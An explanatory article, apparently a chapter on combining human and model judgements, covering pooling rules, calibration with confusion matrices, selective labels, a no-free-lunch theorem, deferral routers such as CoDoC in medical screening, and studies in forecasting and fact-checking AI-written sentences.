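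Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a similar regression to combine neuroscientists' and language models' judgements about which research abstracts were real and which had altered results. Each source's input was its confidence, positive for one option and negative for the other. The experts made 503 judgements on 100 test cases. To predict each case, the researchers fitted the rule only on judgements of the other 99. A clinic should likewise leave out all of a patient's visits when predicting any one of them, since data from the first visit already contain the answer for the second.

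More elaborate versions of the regression, such as one that included the product of the two inputs, didn't improve the predictions. The plain regression also did better than a detailed Bayesian model of the same teams, and took seconds to fit instead of 12 to 13 days.

### When the human gives only a label

Many records contain only a verdict, such as "ill" or "healthy". Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine such labels with a model's calibrated probabilities. Their method requires the human's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label to cases of each true type. Suppose the clinician's record looks like this:

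| | She says "ill" | She says "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 80% | 20% |
| Patient is healthy | 10% | 90% |

The model gives a patient a 30% probability of disease and the clinician says "healthy". For each possible truth, multiply the model's probability by the share of such patients whom she calls healthy:

- ill: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06
- healthy: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

Dividing 0.06 by the total of 0.69 gives a probability of 8.7%, so the patient goes home. If she had said "ill", the products would have been 0.24 and 0.07, and the probability 77%.

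Like the blood marker, her label multiplies the odds, in this case by 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. As with the independent-evidence formula, this assumes that her label is unrelated to the model's probability among patients with the same true state. The assumption can fail if she tends to miss the same small tumours that the model gives low probabilities. Her "healthy" is then weaker evidence in those cases, and the formula will give too low a probability.

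Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on images labelled by online workers and found only weak dependence of this kind. On small photographs in ten categories, the people were wrong 4.6% of the time, one of the models 6.1% and their combination 2.9%. On distorted photographs in 16 categories, the error rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. The method needed the model's probabilities, since a version that used only the model's top category didn't help on the ten-category images. Combining two models in the same way often failed to beat the better one, probably because their mistakes were too similar.

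### How many past cases are enough

Kerrigan and colleagues report that ten labelled images were enough for the combination to beat both the human and the model. That is surprisingly few, because a confusion matrix for ten categories has 100 entries. Nearly all of the entries came from a starting assumption that the human is equally accurate in every category and about as accurate as the model was on its training images. Ten images were enough because this assumption was roughly true, which a clinic can't count on with a new clinician and a rare disease. A full logistic regression sometimes had slightly lower error rates but needed far more data.

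For a rare disease, the number of ill patients limits what the clinic can learn. With a base rate of 5%, 200 past patients include about 10 who are ill. If the clinician recognized 8 of them, her true recognition rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. In the example above, her judgment of "healthy" would then lower the model's 30% to between 3% and 20%, a range that includes the biopsy threshold. With 2,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the range would still be about 6% to 12%.

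Uncertainty of this kind explains why equal weights can beat estimated ones, a pattern that economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The estimated weight is best for the past cases, but part of what it fits is luck. For a linear pool with one fitted weight, this raises the expected Brier score on new cases by roughly

(score with the best weight) / (number of past cases).

In the earlier example, the clinician's Brier score was 0.14 and the model's was 0.100. Combining them with the best weight gave 0.098, and equal weights gave 0.105. Equal weights scored 0.0067 worse than the best weight, so they beat a weight estimated from fewer than about 15 past cases. The model alone scored only 0.0017 worse, so it beats a weight estimated from fewer than about 60. For a rare disease, these thresholds are probably higher, because most patients get low probabilities from both sources and their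 cases provide little information about the weights.

A compromise is to shrink the estimate towards a safe default, which is the better source alone when one source is clearly better. In the logistic regression, this means penalizing departures from a = 0, b_H = 0 and b_M = 1, so that the clinician gains influence only as evidence for her accumulates. In the example with labels, the clinic might count only half of the shift in log odds estimated from her record. Her label of "healthy" would then lower the probability from 30% to 17% instead of 8.7%, and the patient would have a biopsy. The clinic can choose the amount of shrinkage by testing several values on cases left out of the fit.

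Kerrigan and colleagues also use shrinkage, but towards the assumption that the human is as good as the model. With little data, their method therefore gives weight to a new clinician's estimate, whereas shrinking towards the model alone gives it none at first. Shrinking towards the model alone is safer if the model has a long record and the clinician has none.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The clinic often knows the outcome only for patients it decided to biopsy. This is called the selective labels problem, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

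Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 3% probability of disease, and its estimate is accurate: 30 of them are ill. The clinician thinks 50 of these patients look unwell and sends them for a biopsy, which finds the disease in 15. Among the biopsied patients, the rate of disease is 30%, so the model seems to underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. If the clinic instead counts everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the rate among all 1,000 is 1.5%, half the true figure. A regression on either set of records would give the wrong coefficients.

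The first error arises because the clinician acted on something she didn't log. If biopsies had depended only on the two logged probabilities, a correctly specified regression on the biopsied patients would still be accurate, though the data would provide little information about patients to whom both sources gave low probabilities, since none of them would have had a biopsy.

The best remedy is to learn the outcomes of patients who went home. In their study of bleeding, Alur and colleagues counted a return to hospital within 30 days as a sign that a discharged patient should have stayed. For admitted patients, the sign was urgent treatment, which was usually ordered by specialists rather than by the emergency doctors whose judgement was being tested. A clinic could also biopsy a small random sample of patients just below the threshold, where the expected harm from an extra biopsy is low.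 When engineers oversee AI agents, the outcomes of the plans they stop are missing. A company can run some of these plans in an isolated copy of its systems to see what they would have done.

### Why no fixed rule is always safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no combination rule works everywhere without data from past cases. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, when false positives and false negatives count equally. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same source, on some set of cases it is wrong more often than even the least accurate source.

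Averaging is one way to combine the two probabilities. Suppose an engineer and a monitoring model assess 950 suspicious plans, and each gives every plan either a 75% or a 30% probability of being unsafe. The company stops any plan that is more likely than not to be unsafe.

| Engineer | Monitor | Plans | Unsafe | Average | Decision by average | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 700 | 560 | 75% | stop | stop |
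| 75% | 30% | 100 | 40 | 52.5% | stop | run |
| 30% | 75% | 100 | 40 | 52.5% | stop | run |
| 30% | 30% | 50 | 5 | 30% | run | run |

Both sources are calibrated. For example, the engineer gives 75% to 800 plans, of which 600 are unsafe. Deciding by either source alone gives the right decision on 705 plans, but deciding by the average does so on only 685. The average still has a better Brier score than either source, 0.180 against 0.191. The linear pool's guarantee about scores therefore doesn't extend to decisions.

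The table shows that only 40% of the disputed plans were unsafe, so the company should run them. That rule is right on 725 plans, more than either source, and a logistic regression on the two log odds would produce it. On the records used for fitting, choosing the more common outcome in each row is at least as accurate as either source, because following one source in every row is one of the options. On new cases it can be less accurate, but only because of estimation error or changed conditions.

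The theorem also applies to the fitted rule if the company treats it as fixed and uses it elsewhere. In a department where 60% of the disputed plans are unsafe, running them would be wrong more often than following either source, even if both were still calibrated. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but Peng and colleagues name two conditions under which methods can still succeed. Either the sources are independent, or there is data on how their predictions and the outcomes are related. Since nobody can simply assume that a person and a model are independent, Peng and colleagues favour using data.

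The theorem also has an exception for certainty. If a calibrated source reports exactly 0% or 100%, following it is always safe, whatever the other source reports. One source could therefore make all the decisions while the other overrules only obvious errors, such as a scan that belongs to another patient. A report of 95% doesn't qualify, because the cases where the other source disagrees may be the ones where the 95% is wrong.

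### What a label leaves out

Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the person has a calibrated probability in mind but reports only a label. They prove that a combination can then stay calibrated within the groups that the model distinguishes, but generally not within those that the person distinguishes.

In the running case, the clinician might say "healthy" for one patient to whom she privately gives a 2% chance of disease and another to whom she gives 9%. If the model gives both patients 30%, the combination gives both 8.7%, even though they belong to groups with different rates of disease. No information is lost from the model's probability, because the formula uses it in full. In a simulation with the best possible rule for combining a label with a model's probability, the expected calibration error was zero within the model's groups. Within the human's groups, it was 0.09 when the two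 sources' evidence overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent.

The method of Kerrigan and colleagues can make a perfect model's probability less accurate. Suppose the model has extracted all the information in a scan and gives a probability of 30%, and the clinician has looked only at the same scan. Her label adds no information, so the probability should stay at 30%, but the formula lowers it to 8.7%.

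Nalisnick and colleagues made an image classifier more or less confident before combining its predictions with human labels. When the people and the classifier saw the same images, the best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combination. They then ran a test on skin lesions with simulated humans. When the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, which the classifier didn't see, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination.

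Combining can still help despite both results. The image experiments by Kerrigan and colleagues show that a combination can beat both sources without being calibrated within every group that the human distinguishes. Where the sources share evidence, a regression fitted on cases with both the label and the model's probability can estimate how little the label adds, which avoids counting that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest ways to recover what the label leaves out, including collecting several judgements per case. An easier option for the clinic is to ask the clinician for a probability. Her 2% and her 9% then enter the regression as different values, and the fitted coefficients can correct for any overconfidence.

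## What happened when separate judgements were pooled

A human and a model combined can outperform the better of the two only if the weaker one corrects enough of the stronger one's errors. Researchers have tested how often this happens by collecting human and model judgements separately and combining them with a formula. The combined judgements were usually more accurate than either source alone at classifying images and diagnosing written cases. Results in forecasting are mixed, and in a tournament held in late 2025 no pairing of a human with a model beat the best model alone. Overall, these results are still better than those in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses, where human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better source alone.

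### Distorted photographs

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four noise levels. The photographs came from 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". The 145 participants chose a category for each image they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers gave a probability for every category.

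The statistical model assumes that the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the right one. The person's scores can be correlated with the classifier's. Software uses images with known answers to estimate how much higher the right category's score tends to be and how strong the correlation is. For a new image, it works out which hidden scores could have produced the person's label and confidence rating, and then finds the most probable category.

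On images not used for fitting, the person and classifier together were right 93.3% of the time at the lowest noise level and 74.8% at the highest. Their accuracy depended heavily on confidence. At the highest noise level, it fell to 73.8% without the person's confidence ratings, 70.1% without the classifier's probabilities, and 63.6% when both were removed along with a correction for mistakes specific to certain categories.

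Steyvers and colleagues compared these pairs with two people or two classifiers, which are usually harder to beat than one. The mixed pair often won, but a person paired with AlexNet, a weak classifier, didn't always beat two people. Kerrigan and colleagues compared their combination more directly with single sources, and on distorted photographs it made fewer errors than either the people or the model alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also reports a gain on image classification, where weighting answers by confidence was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for always following the AI.

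The mixed pairs did well because people and classifiers found different images hard. The correlation between their hidden scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. To see how this trades off against accuracy, let d be a source's average score for the right category minus its average score for a wrong one, measured in standard deviations. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine, the pair's value is

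combined d = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρd_Hd_M) / (1 − ρ²)].

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images. With 16 categories, that corresponds to a d of about 2.7. Adding an equally accurate classifier that has a correlation of 0.71 with the first would raise accuracy to about 85%. The table shows how accurate a person must be to help as much as that second classifier.

| Correlation between person and classifier | Accuracy the person needs |
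|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.33 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 75% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Steyvers and colleagues chose to match their data. A person who is much worse than the classifier can therefore be a better partner for it than another good classifier, but this advantage shrinks quickly as the person's errors become more like the classifier's. Beating the classifier alone is easier than beating a pair of classifiers. If the correlation and both accuracies are known, adding the person helps unless d_H = ρd_M, when it makes no difference. Bates and Granger's formula gives the less accurate source a weight of zero at the same point.

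### When most of the models are better than the person

Yáñez and colleagues tested their regression on the same photographs. At the highest noise level, most of the classifiers were more accurate than people. Across 7,239 human judgements, adding a person's judgement still improved every team of one or two classifiers.

The researchers then turned to the neuroscience task, in which 171 experts and three Llama 2 language models tried to tell real abstracts from altered ones. They measured a model's confidence by how much more predictable one version of the abstract was to the model than the other. Although the models were more accurate than the experts, adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models.

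On the neuroscience task, teams with an expert reliably beat teams without one only when the regression used each source's confidence as well as its choice. Experts were right more often when they were confident, so a rule that weighted judgements by confidence could follow them mostly in those cases. On the photograph task, removing confidence made no difference to the mixed teams.

The study's design made it more likely that the experts could contribute. The researchers avoided the stronger models available because a much better model might leave nothing for a person to add. They also used abstracts altered by GPT-4 instead of by neuroscientists, because the gap between experts and models was smaller on those. The result shows that a person who performs worse than the model can still help, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

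### Diagnoses of written cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors. Physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses or ranked lists of diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave them to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each model for its five most probable diagnoses.

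Their rule gives a diagnosis 1 point if it is first on a list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. It multiplies each source's points by that source's weight, then adds them up. Suppose the model has a weight of 1 and the physician 0.8 (invented numbers). The model lists heart failure first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the physician lists only the clot. Heart failure gets 1 point and the clot gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the clot moves to first place. If the clot weren't on the model's list, it would get 0.8 and come second. A single physician with a lower weight than the model can therefore choose between the model's candidates or add a new one, but can't put the new one first.

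The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one physician still improved every model, and even the group of all five. One physician combined with one model also did better than the physician alone, so the combination beat both sources.

There was much room for improvement. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was on the list. The model shown is the one that missed it least often. The last column is calculated from the reported overlap between the two sources' misses.

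| Human source | Humans list it | Model lists it | At least one lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 51% | 66% | 76% |
| Five physicians, pooled | 78% | 66% | 85% |

These percentages probably understate what physicians know, because a physician could submit a single diagnosis while each model had to give five. The platform chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they found an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

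Part of the gain also depends on the kind of question. The terminology the researchers used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two sources that are both wrong can easily name different diseases. When a physician and a model agreed, they were therefore more likely to be right. A physician and a model made the same wrong first choice less often than two models did. A clinic that asks whether a patient has one particular disease loses this advantage, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

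### Forecasts by crowds and markets

In forecasting, the human source is usually a crowd. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, describe SAGE, a system that combined human forecasts with statistical models on 398 questions in 2019. The best SAGE method had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best method that used only a separate control group of people. (Their version of the score runs from 0 to 2.)

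Most of this improvement came from the human forecasts and how they were averaged, rather than from adding the models to the pool. Applying SAGE's way of averaging people's forecasts to the control group would have produced 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own forecasters would have brought that to 97%, leaving about 3% for the models. However, some of those forecasters had seen a model's output, so their judgements weren't fully separate and the models may have contributed more than 3%. On questions covered by the strongest model, adding model forecasts to the pool improved the Brier score by 2% to 3%, which wasn't statistically significant. The models were more useful when few people had answered a question.

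Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, combined forecasts from a language-model system with those of human crowds. They gave the crowd four times the system's weight, a ratio they chose on separate validation questions. The combined forecast scored 0.146 and the crowd alone 0.149, where lower is better. On questions where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, even an equal-weight average did slightly better than the crowd, scoring 0.237 against 0.24.

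Later studies used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of language-model agents that search the news. *ForecastGym* (2026) averaged the forecasts of four models. The table gives Brier scores.

| Test | Market alone | Model alone | Weight on model | Blend |
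|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.079 |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.2 | 0.179 |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.5 | 0.189 |

Only the blend in the first row beat both sources. It is also the best evidence for blending with markets, since it covers 1,610 forecasting questions and the weight had a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47. The questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so leaving out one question at a time would keep other questions about the same event in the fitting data. This probably matters little, because there is only one weight to fit.

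The second row isn't really a test of separate judgements, because the model had apparently already used the market's information. Its score of 0.075 matches its score when the prompt included the market price, and without the price it scored 0.085. Adding the price again therefore couldn't be expected to help much.

### A tournament that the best model won alone

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the results. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

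The score was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the final one, where 1 is perfect and random ordering averages 0. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. An equal-weight combination of Gemini and the best investor scored 0.67. No human-model pairing beat its better member. The only pairing of any kind that did was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.77, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

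These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 projects. Gemini was also picked as the best of about 20 models after the results were in, so its score looks somewhat better than a company could expect from a model chosen in advance. When Csaszar and colleagues tested the models on 26 new projects, scores were slightly lower and the models' ranking changed considerably, though Gemini remained among the best.

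### Why the results differ

The Brier test from the section on correlated errors explains why blending with the market helped in one study and not in the other. The less accurate source deserves some weight only if the gap between the two sources' scores is smaller than the disagreement between their forecasts. On the heavily traded markets, the gap was 0.015 and the fitted weight implies a disagreement of about 0.045, well above the gap, so the model deserved some weight. In *ForecastGym*, the gap was 0.043 and the blends' scores imply a disagreement of only about 0.034, so any positive weight on the models would have made the forecast worse.

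A similar calculation works for the Kickstarter tournament. If Gemini's score of 0.74 and the investor's 0.45 combine to give 0.67, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. At that correlation, the best possible weights would raise Gemini's score by less than 0.001. Giving the investor half the weight was therefore only part of the problem, because Gemini's ranking already contained nearly everything useful in the investor's.

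This isn't surprising, because everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The investors couldn't inspect a prototype or call a supplier, so nobody could have known something the others didn't, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A clinician who examines the patient has evidence that a model reading only the scan lacks, so the tournament is a poor guide to what she can add.

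The same model can deserve most of the weight when combined with one person's judgement and much less when combined with a group's. In the physicians' results, one physician was worse than the best model at listing the correct diagnosis, but five together were better. On questions with suitable historical data, SAGE's best method gave a statistical model the weight of eight average forecasters. The model would therefore get half the total weight when combined with eight such forecasters, and 89% when combined with one.

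Markets are even harder to improve on. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), a crowd of language models had a Brier score of 0.20 and a human crowd 0.19, which was not a significant difference. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of its models had about twice the market's Brier score. It points out that the earlier human crowd was made up of volunteers who each gave a forecast at one point in time, whereas traders keep responding to news and to each other. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), therefore recommends comparing models with both ordinary crowds and superforecasters. The blends with markets probably understate how much weight the model should get in a clinic with one clinician per patient.

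A model may still help when the crowd is unsure. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models were most competitive with the market when its price was near 50%, and least competitive when the price was near 0% or 100%. This fits Halawi and colleagues' result for questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. One fixed weight for all questions may therefore give the model too little influence on uncertain questions and too much on the others.

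**The scoring rule.** Pooling can improve a Brier score merely by making overconfident probabilities more moderate. A rank correlation isn't affected by such changes if the order stays the same. But it treats misordering two failed projects like misordering two successful ones, which an investor wouldn't. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also calculated how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of the most that any five could have raised. The managers' group scored 85% and the best investor 50%, although the best investor had done better by rank correlation. Several models scored between 83% and 89%, so the managers were no longer clearly worse than the models. A combination that fails by rank correlation might therefore succeed by a measure closer to the actual decision, or the reverse. The improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 in the market study also doesn't show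 that anyone would have made better decisions.

Steyvers, Yáñez, Zöller and their colleagues all tested their rules on cases they hadn't used to fit them, so their gains aren't just the result of fitting noise. A harder test is to take a weight from one study and use it unchanged in another. *ForecastGym* reused the weight of 0.2 that Halawi and colleagues had given the model. Combined forecasts with that weight were more accurate than the crowd's in 2024, but not more accurate than the market's in 2026. A published weight may likewise fail to help a hospital that copies it, even if the original study was careful.

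### What better models do to the human's weight

Most of the positive results come from models that newer ones have outperformed. Steyvers and colleagues used image classifiers such as AlexNet, Yáñez and colleagues used Llama 2, and Zöller and colleagues used GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The Kickstarter tournament used newer models, but better ones are now available.

Under Steyvers and colleagues' formula, upgrading a classifier can reduce how much a person adds to its accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 57% of images, a classifier is right on 80%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.33. The best rule gives her scores about a third of the weight, and the pair is right on 85%. If the classifier improves to 94%, her best weight falls to about a fifth and the pair is right on about 95%, so she adds one percentage point instead of five. If the new classifier's scores are also more like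 hers, with a correlation of 0.5, her weight falls to about 7% and she adds almost nothing.

The drop should be smaller for a clinician who has evidence the model lacks. A better model gets more out of the scan, so the clinician's reading of it adds less, but the model still has no information about a lump she felt but nobody recorded. If a clinic replaces its model and keeps the old weights, it will probably give her reading of the scan too much influence. If it discards her estimate because the new model is more accurate, it will also lose what she learned from the examination. It should run the new model on past cases, using only the data available at the time, and refit the weights with the clinician's original estimates.

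## Routing each case to the human or the model

Pooling needs an estimate from the clinician for every patient, even when her estimate is very unlikely to change the decision. Routing saves her time by using only one source per patient. In the simplest version, the clinic accepts the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and asks the clinician otherwise. The drawback is that no decision combines her evidence with the model's.

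### The deferral rule

Nalisnick and colleagues state the rule that makes the fewest errors when all errors count equally. The router, the software that chooses between the sources, should ask the human if

chance that the human is right > chance that the model is right.

The model's and the human's chances of being right are both averages over all the cases that look the same to the router. Suppose a calibrated monitoring model is 85% confident that an AI agent's plan is safe. If engineers judge 90% of such plans correctly, an engineer should assess it, but if they judge only 80% correctly, the model's answer should stand. The model's low confidence is therefore not enough reason to ask a human, who may be right even less often on the same cases.

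The clinic's 10% threshold implies that a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, so its router should compare expected harm, with a needless biopsy counted as 1 and a missed disease as 9. Suppose the clinician recognizes 80% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, as in the earlier example with labels. If the model gives each patient in a group a 30% probability of disease, following the model means a biopsy for everyone. The expected harm is then 0.70 per patient, because 70% are healthy. Following the clinician gives 0.30 × 0.20 × 9 = 0.54 for the ill patients she misses, plus 0.70 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.07 for the healthy ones she sends for a biopsy. The total is 0.61, so the clinician should decide these cases.

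| Model's probability | Model's decision | Cost of following the model | Cost of following the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | send home | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5% | send home | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 30% | biopsy | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 50% | biopsy | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The clinician is the better choice when the model's probability is between 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, the harm from her false alarms would outweigh the benefit of the few cases she would catch. Above it, she would send too many ill patients home. The range narrows when her time is taken into account. If an examination is counted as a tenth as bad as a needless biopsy, the range is 2.7% to 29.6%. The patient in the running case, whom the model puts at 30%, would then have a biopsy without her opinion.

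If we don't count her time, the range of model probabilities from 1.4% to 33% is also where her label changes the decision under Kerrigan and colleagues' formula. At 30%, as in the earlier example, her label determines whether the patient has a biopsy. At 50%, the formula returns 18% or 89% depending on her label, and the patient has a biopsy either way. So if she gives only a yes-or-no label, and her errors are unrelated to the model's probability among patients with the same true state, ideal routing leads to the same decisions as ideal pooling and takes less of her time.

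### When routing beats pooling

Routing is like a linear pool whose weights are 0 or 1 and can change from case to case. Changing the weights helps when one source is clearly better on an identifiable group of cases. Suppose one of a clinic's scanners is faulty, and the model's output for scans from that machine is nearly random. A pool with the same weights for every patient would mix this noise into the result, while a router can send those patients to the clinician. A regression with separate weights for each scanner would also work, but it needs enough past cases from the faulty one.

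Pooling is better than routing when both sources have useful evidence about the same patient. In the earlier example, two independent estimates of 8% combined to 13%, which was high enough for a biopsy. With routing, the decision would have rested on a single 8% estimate, and the patient would have gone home without one.

A clinic can also route first and then pool the two probabilities for the patients it sends to the clinician. This takes no more of her time than routing alone. The clinic should fit the pooling rule to past patients whose model outputs fell in the same range, since the weights that work best across all patients may not suit those with uncertain predictions.

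A router has another weakness when it lacks information the human has. Suppose 100 patients have identical data in the router's input, and the model's decision is right for 80 of them. The clinician would find a decisive sign by touch in 40 of the patients and be right for all 40. She would be right for 36 of the other 60, so her overall accuracy would be 76%. The router compares 76% with 80% and sends everyone to the model. If the model is equally accurate in both groups, sending the 40 patients with the sign to the clinician and the rest to the model would get 88 right.

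Nalisnick and colleagues prove that no router working from the same inputs can close such a gap. Pooling works better here because the formula uses the clinician's estimate, which reflects her finding. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that the more finely a human distinguishes between cases, the more finely the router must do so. At the extreme, a router that could predict exactly when the clinician is right would contain so much of her knowledge that the clinic might not need her.

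### Fitting the router to past cases

The simplest way to fit a threshold is to try many values on past cases. For each value, the clinic counts how many decisions would have been right if the clinician had handled every case below it and the model the rest, and picks the value with the highest count. Only cases where exactly one of the two was right affect the choice. If there are few such cases, many thresholds tie for the highest count, and one or two unusual patients may determine which one is chosen.

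*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a router for medical images that reduces this problem by smoothing. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate smooth curves for how the model's scores are distributed among ill and healthy patients, for each conclusion the clinician might reach. It uses these curves to calculate the expected advantage of asking the clinician at each score, and defers to the clinician wherever that advantage is positive. A setting controls how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm. Smoothing beat a plain threshold search when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, but made almost no difference with large sets.

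CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome for each past case, not the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough (Dvijotham and Cemgil, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, 2023). A hospital can therefore add it to a commercial model that it isn't allowed to modify. As in the running case, the router typically accepts the model's decision at very low and very high scores and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

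### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Routing cases by confidence predates CoDoC, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* had already tested a system in which a model classified the chest X-rays it was confident about, over half of the test set, and a group of radiologists classified the rest. The combination diagnosed pneumonia more accurately than the model or the radiologists alone. The CoDoC study was much broader, covering several models, countries and diseases.

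CoDoC's largest breast-screening test used records from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. The table compares this practice with a version of CoDoC that defers some cases to the human readers. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the screening flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

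| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The first CoDoC setting was better than both sources on both measures and reduced the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

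Among 10,000 women with the same rate of cancer, the second setting would find about five more cancers than the human readers but cause about 100 more false alarms. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse than the readers' because their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, which is a generous margin when nearly everyone screened is healthy.

On a US dataset with a different model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while cutting human readings by 53%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one.

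In the tuberculosis study, CoDoC chose between radiologists and each of five commercial models to decide who in Bangladesh needed a laboratory test after a chest X-ray. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the models but brought no significant gain for the two strongest. To find out whether a better router could have done more, the researchers fitted one with up to ten separate deferral ranges directly on the test data. This should overstate the benefit, but those two models still gained almost nothing. Other hospitals can run the same check before buying a router. If a router fitted to the same cases it is scored on barely beats the model alone, no router that uses only the model's score will do much better.

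All of these tests used historical records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil state that the research didn't take place in real clinical settings. The English readers had read every scan as part of normal screening. With CoDoC they would see only the uncertain scans, where cancer is more common, and they might read those differently.

Later work has often found that the main benefit is saved labour. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar approach to staging liver disease. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model at early scarring, and routing reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a different workflow for retinal photographs, in which a model and a person both read each image and an arbitration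 step settles disagreements. This took much less human reading than having two people read each image, and accuracy was comparable in some settings. A later section covers trials of mammography triage.

### Fact-checking AI-written sentences

Jain and colleagues tested routing on the oversight of AI outputs. Human raters and a fact-checking model that could search the web judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers used the model's verdict when its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, was above 62%, and the human vote otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3%.

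The entire gain came from the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The figures in the second row are calculated from the other two rows.

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

In the low-confidence group, the model was right about 169 sentences and the human majority about 200. Using the human answers for this group therefore added about 30 correct verdicts, raising accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. People had to check only 15% of the sentences. If the human majority had decided every sentence, accuracy would have been seven points lower than the model's alone.

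The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored it on. They picked it from a small set of thresholds with the highest accuracy, so some of its advantage may be luck, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. Still, a range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the model alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact value. A better test would apply the 62% threshold unchanged to new sentences.

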